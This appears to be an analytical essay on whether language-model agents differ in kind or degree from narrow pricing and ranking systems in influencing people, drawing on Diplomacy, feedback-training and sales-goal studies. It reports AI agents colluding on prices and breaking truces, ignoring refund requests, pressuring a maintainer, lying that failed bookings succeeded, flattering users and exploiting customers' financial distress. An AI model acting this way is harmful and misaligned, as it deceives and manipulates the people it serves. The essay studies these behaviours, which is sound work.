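The agents' agreements were fragile. Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. The trained Q-learning programs, which could not make agreements, returned to high prices after almost every disturbance. They also left no messages for a competition authority to find, whereas an email proposing a minimum price is the kind of explicit agreement the law targets.

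A simulation can show that a model will think of a tactic and try it, but not that the tactic would work on real people. A real supplier might ask to see the competing quote, and a real competitor might call a lawyer. The simulation also lacks real penalties. In one run, according to TechRepublic, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore emails asking for refunds because there was no clear penalty. An agent might behave better if it faced real customers and courts, or if its instructions asked for more than money.

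A model might also behave as badly in a real business as it does in a benchmark. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs thinks nobody has established whether models distinguish the two the way people distinguish a video game from reality. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) argues that building safe AI requires data from real deployments. The company's real shop has so far produced more evidence of administrative mistakes, such as forgotten staff rotas, than of cartels.

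### What knowledge adds to pricing

The Q-learning programs have no knowledge of markets, yet they get customers to pay more and rivals to compete less. This is consistent with premise 2, which covers only deliberate choices in new situations. A trained program is in a new situation when it is paired with a new partner, and it then loses most of its profit gain until it relearns by trial and error.

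Premise 4, that language-model agents have means which narrow systems lack, is false for setting prices, since both can do it with similar results. But the language-model agents needed hundreds of rounds where the narrow systems needed hundreds of thousands, and they could move to a different market without retraining. A shop that changes its prices once a day could use only the language-model agents, because 300 rounds would take ten months and 850,000 would take more than 2,000 years. The difference in rounds may matter little to a large platform that gets as many trials as a feed ranker does.

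Premise 4 is better supported where the agent can do more than set a price. A narrow system could send an offer to a supplier if its designers had included that action, much as a ride-hailing system offers bonuses to drivers. Fable 5 needed only email, something to sell, and enough knowledge of business to think of the plan "make a competitor dependent on my wholesale prices". Its designers did not have to list that plan among its options.

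## Whether the difference is one of kind or of degree

The difference between Fable 5, which thought of its own plan, and a pricing algorithm could be one of kind, which no amount of extra data would remove. It could also be one of degree, in which case a narrow system might gradually gain the ability to use knowledge of people and institutions to pursue its goals.

### The case for a difference in kind

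Suppose an agent has to get the pedestrian crossing built on Ana's street. It reads the council's rules and learns that a traffic count and 200 signatures oblige the council to vote. It hires a student to count cars, asks neighbours who already want the crossing when they could sign, and files the papers before the deadline. Each step depends on the others. The agent hires the student because the rules require a traffic count, and it asks the neighbours for signatures instead of money because the rules require signatures. No engineer trained the agent on crossings, and it can't learn by repeated practice because there is only one crossing to build.

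A narrow system might do any one of these steps better. A hiring platform could find the student faster, and a notification program could learn which wording gets the most signatures. But somebody would have to see that the steps belong together and connect them. With ten times as much data, a feed ranker would order posts better but still couldn't hire anyone. On this view, choosing a channel that nobody trained the system to use is a different ability from improving within one channel.

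So far there is more evidence that agents choose such channels than that they succeed with them. In AISI's cybersecurity test, an agent decided unprompted to pressure a software maintainer, who turned it down.

### The case for a difference of degree

Language models also learn from data. A model's knowledge of petitions consists of regularities in what people have written about them, and at each step the model outputs one item from a fixed list of word fragments. Narrow systems already have some of the abilities that, according to the opposing argument, only language models have. A feed ranker uses embeddings to predict how a user will react to a video they have not yet seen, and the program that searched formalised tax law worked out the results of plans that nobody had tried.

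Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, develop a graded view of agency. They do not sort systems into agents and non-agents, but name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between
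- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built it for a measurable objective
- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time or rest on long-range predictions

For example, a person doing a literature review with a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers and take the notes. With a more agentic system, the person only has to provide the topic.

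Luna is ahead of a feed ranker on some of these measures but not all. No human checks each feed before a user sees it, while people at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss an employee. Both systems have a measurable objective. Luna planned further ahead than most rankers do, although it forgot parts of its plans. Its clearest lead is in underspecification, because Andon Labs told it to make a profit and left it to work out that a shop needs painters. Knowledge is not one of the four characteristics, but a system with an underspecified goal has to find its own methods, and it finds social ones by drawing on knowledge of people and institutions.

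### How gradual gains can look like a jump

Both cases can be right if a gradual increase in knowledge has abrupt effects. Suppose the plan for the crossing has five steps with ten options each, which makes 10⁵ = 100,000 possible plans. Only one option per step is right, and the agent finds out only at the end whether the plan works. If the agent picks the right option at each step with probability *q*, independently of the other steps, its first plan works with probability *q*⁵.

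| Chance of the right option at each step | Chance that the plan works the first time |
|---|---|
| 10% (guessing) | 0.001% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |

An agent that is right half the time at each step knows a lot more than one that guesses, but it would still have to attempt 32 crossings on average to get one built. An agent that is right 90% of the time at each step will probably get its only crossing built. Someone who compared just the top and bottom rows would think that only one of the two systems can do the task.

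The result depends on feedback arriving late. If the agent could try each step separately and learn at once whether it had worked, it would never need more than ten tries per step, or 50 in all, and trial and error would do nearly as well as knowledge. A ride-hailing company that tests bonuses on a wet evening is in roughly this position. The difference therefore looks like one of kind mainly for long plans that an agent gets few chances to try.

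### Cicero, a negotiator confined to a game

If the ability to use natural language separated the two kinds of system, Cicero would be on the same side as Luna. Researchers at Meta introduced Cicero in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate before they submit their moves. Some earlier Diplomacy programs exchanged messages in a simple structured language, but the strongest played in silence. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes how researchers gave silent programs a fixed protocol for negotiating joint plans as binding contracts. Cicero could write anything in English. Programs for this one game therefore range from silence through fixed protocols to free conversation, as one would expect on the graded view.

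*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes Cicero, an agent that combined a language model with planning algorithms. Cicero inferred the other players' beliefs and intentions from their messages, and wrote its own messages to serve its plans. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this success came from the messages. They ran 180 games, each between seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. Supply centres are the territories that decide the game. The most useful kind of real message gained a copy only 0.2 more of them than random messages from old games (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8 more.

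A copy of Cicero may be unusually hard to persuade, but about two dozen games with people gave similar results. Wongkamjan and colleagues had the human players enter their planned moves before any discussion, and counted a player as persuaded if they then switched to a move that someone else had asked for. Cicero won nearly every game, but it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the humans.

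Cicero had a model of people and could send them free-form messages, but it won mostly by choosing good moves. It couldn't use its English to hire a student or read a council's rules, because its designers had connected the language model only to the game of Diplomacy. An agent can therefore negotiate in natural language and still have very few ways to pursue its goals through people and institutions.

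### Language models trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, combined the two kinds of system in a different way, by training a language model on the sort of signal that engineers use for feed rankers. Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked to users simulated by a language model, which rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then updated the model.

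Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted approval for gambling, drug use or theft. Williams and colleagues then had only some of the therapy users reward this encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to target them while behaving properly with the vast majority of the others.

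The 2% had background notes that described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. To check whether the model needed such a meaningful cue, Williams and colleagues ran a version in which half the users rewarded harmful encouragement and could be identified only by their favourite colour, which was red for them and blue for the rest. The model learned to target these users faster than it had learned to target the gullible ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may make a model more careful with a user, in which case its knowledge of people slowed the training down.

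The language model learned from feedback to use red to get approval, though there is no reason for the two to be linked. This is good evidence that the difference is one of degree, because a ranker learns to influence people in much the same way.

The model's next behaviour is harder to fit into that view. One simulated user, a pharmacist, was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called this a temporary loan and advised her to watch the inventory so that no one would notice. A ranker could promote such advice only if somebody had already written it. When Williams and colleagues filtered dishonest conversations out of the booking data, the model instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Feedback selected this tactic, but the model could produce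 it only because it already had information about what discourages travellers.

All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would. The effects reported with real users are milder. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a version of Meta's chatbot partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users leave on about 0.1% of its messages. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the most strongly trained version received 28% more of these reactions than a version without the training. Its tone also became more "bubbly". When the training went too far, the model repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the training had apparently reinforced saying goodbye. Han and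 colleagues do not report that the model singled out vulnerable people.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale in late April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update included several changes, one of which was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its account does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

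The tests before release did not catch the problem. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI went by the users' reaction. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to detect that it has started trying too hard to please them.

OpenAI reduced much of the harm on the Sunday night by rewriting the model's standing instructions, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. The partial success of the rewrite suggests one way the model still differed from a ranker. Its new habits came partly from feedback, but OpenAI could weaken them by telling it in words how to behave.

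OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This may help, but a longer horizon also risks making it worthwhile to change the user, as counting clicks over ten showings did in the example of the ranker with two items.

### The same harm with and without intent

If levers and models of people can both do damage, what difference does knowledge of people make? Carroll, Chan and others analyse manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Their analysis is easiest to apply when a lever and a model of people lead to the same result.

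*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline customer who asks a chat assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and mentions that money is extremely tight. With no sales goal, the language model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When it had hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason. Instead of an assistant, another airline might use a narrow program that has learned which customers accept a voucher if the voucher button comes first.

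| | Button program | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Training rewards every voucher that a customer accepts | Training rewards following instructions, and these name the voucher |
| Intent | Predicts that the customer will accept, without representing why | Uses the customer's lack of money as an argument |
| Covertness | The customer doesn't know why the button comes first | The customer doesn't know that the assistant has a goal |
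| Harm | $420 − $150 = $270 | $420 − $150 = $270 |

The harm is the same under a definition that Carroll and colleagues cite, by which an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. The button might do more harm in total. If a million customers see it and it persuades two more in every hundred, they lose 20,000 × $270 = $5.4 million. An assistant that persuades 40 more in every hundred, but talks to only 10,000 customers, costs them 4,000 × $270 = $1.08 million.

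Knowledge makes the most difference to intent. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. The assistant's use of the customer's words fits this definition fairly well, but it isn't clear that the button program lacks intent. Carroll and colleagues also report a definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which roughly requires that the system had alternatives and that its action was at least as good as any of them according to its own model and goals. A program that predicts acceptance for each order of buttons and picks the best order arguably meets that requirement.

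Intent therefore also seems to come in degrees, depending on how much a system can predict. The button program predicts a click, while a language model could also predict that the customer can't pay the rent with a voucher and that somebody short of money may not have the energy to argue.

Whether an influence is covert depends on what the customer knows, regardless of what the system knows. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness. In their view, people who are aware of an influence are being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. But Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, point out that a guilt trip can manipulate people who are fully aware of it.

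Legislators have to decide whether intent should matter. Franklin and colleagues discuss the amendments to the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. One clause would have banned systems that exploit a person's economic situation "with the objective or to the effect" of distorting behaviour in a significantly harmful way. The button program could fall under this clause through its effect alone, if a court accepted that the loss was significant. A clause on "purposefully manipulative" techniques would be much easier to apply to the assistant than to the button program.

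### Knowledge, access, standing and willingness

Besides knowledge, access and standing, a system needs willingness, which here means only that it takes a step that the other three allow.

Access doesn't distinguish the two kinds of system, because engineers can give either one an email account. Nor does standing, because both usually rely on the standing of the company that operates them. Drivers accept terms from a ride-hailing company, not from its dispatch program, and Luna's employees have contracts with Andon Labs. An established company's narrow system may well have more standing to rely on than a startup's new agent.

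Language models vary a lot in their willingness to use what they know about people to pursue a goal. Jiang and colleagues gave 15 models hidden sales goals in 540 everyday scenarios and collected 619,600 replies. They did not train the models on feedback, so the models could not learn during the study which tactics influence people. In each scenario, the goal was to promote the option that the model did not recommend when it had no goal. Fourteen of the models pushed this option, and 12 of them used a customer's distress or money trouble to do it. Among the nine open models, the share of replies that pushed it rose from 13.9% with no goal to 54.1% with one.

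Each troubled customer had a counterpart who reported the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. When the models had a goal, their use of the customer's circumstances as leverage rose by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for their counterparts, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for theirs. The models made less use of a customer's ignorance than of a customer's expertise, so they did not simply exploit every weakness.

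The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of its replies, even when the instructions promised points for success. It presumably has the same knowledge as the other models of how to sell a voucher to a worried customer, so it is probably less willing to use it.

A model's willingness to manipulate people is also distinct from its effectiveness at doing so. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour change, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in three countries. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of 10,101 people in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict its success. They also describe an experiment in which people took advice from GPT-4o while it had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of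 choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful.

A ranker has a crude version of the split between knowledge and willingness. If engineers set the weight on replies to zero, the system can still predict which posts will start an argument, but it no longer promotes them for that reason. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms have had to deliberately push angry posts and clickbait down the feed. So a system can leave what it has learned unused without being a language model.

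That leaves breadth of knowledge as the factor that best distinguishes language-model agents from narrow systems. A dispatch program given an email account would have nothing to write, whereas a language-model agent already has the knowledge of whom to write to and what to ask, and could start as soon as someone gave it an account. But breadth is also a matter of degree, so it does not establish a difference in kind.

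### Observations that would favour each view

One useful experiment would be to change which actions work and then tell the system about the change. Carroll and colleagues report a proposal by Kenton and others to define agents, roughly, as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. Researchers could tell the model trained on favourite colours that users who like red now reward honest warnings. If it switched at once, it would be using the colour as information about people. If it kept encouraging those users until somebody retrained it, it would be using the colour only as a cue for a trained response. If language models always switched and narrow systems never did, that would favour a difference in kind. If the difference is one of degree, there should be many partial cases, including language models that adapt to some changes but not others.

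Another test would be for researchers to write the rules of an invented society, with its own kinds of promise, property and petition, and ask agents to get something built there. If success fell steadily as the rules moved away from anything in the training text, that would suggest a difference of degree. If it hardly fell, the agents would be doing more than repeating familiar patterns. Results so far are mixed. An open model found many of the loopholes that researchers planted in the rules of fictional worlds, but GPT-5's ability to plan around characters' beliefs varied more between settings than people's did.

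A third approach would start with a narrow system. Engineers could train it, without any text, on feeds, prices, job offers and formal rules together, adding one kind of output at a time. If it began to combine these in ways nobody had trained, such as hiring someone to satisfy a rule, it would be hard to maintain that the difference is one of kind. If it became excellent at each task but never connected them, the case for a difference in kind would be much stronger than it is now.
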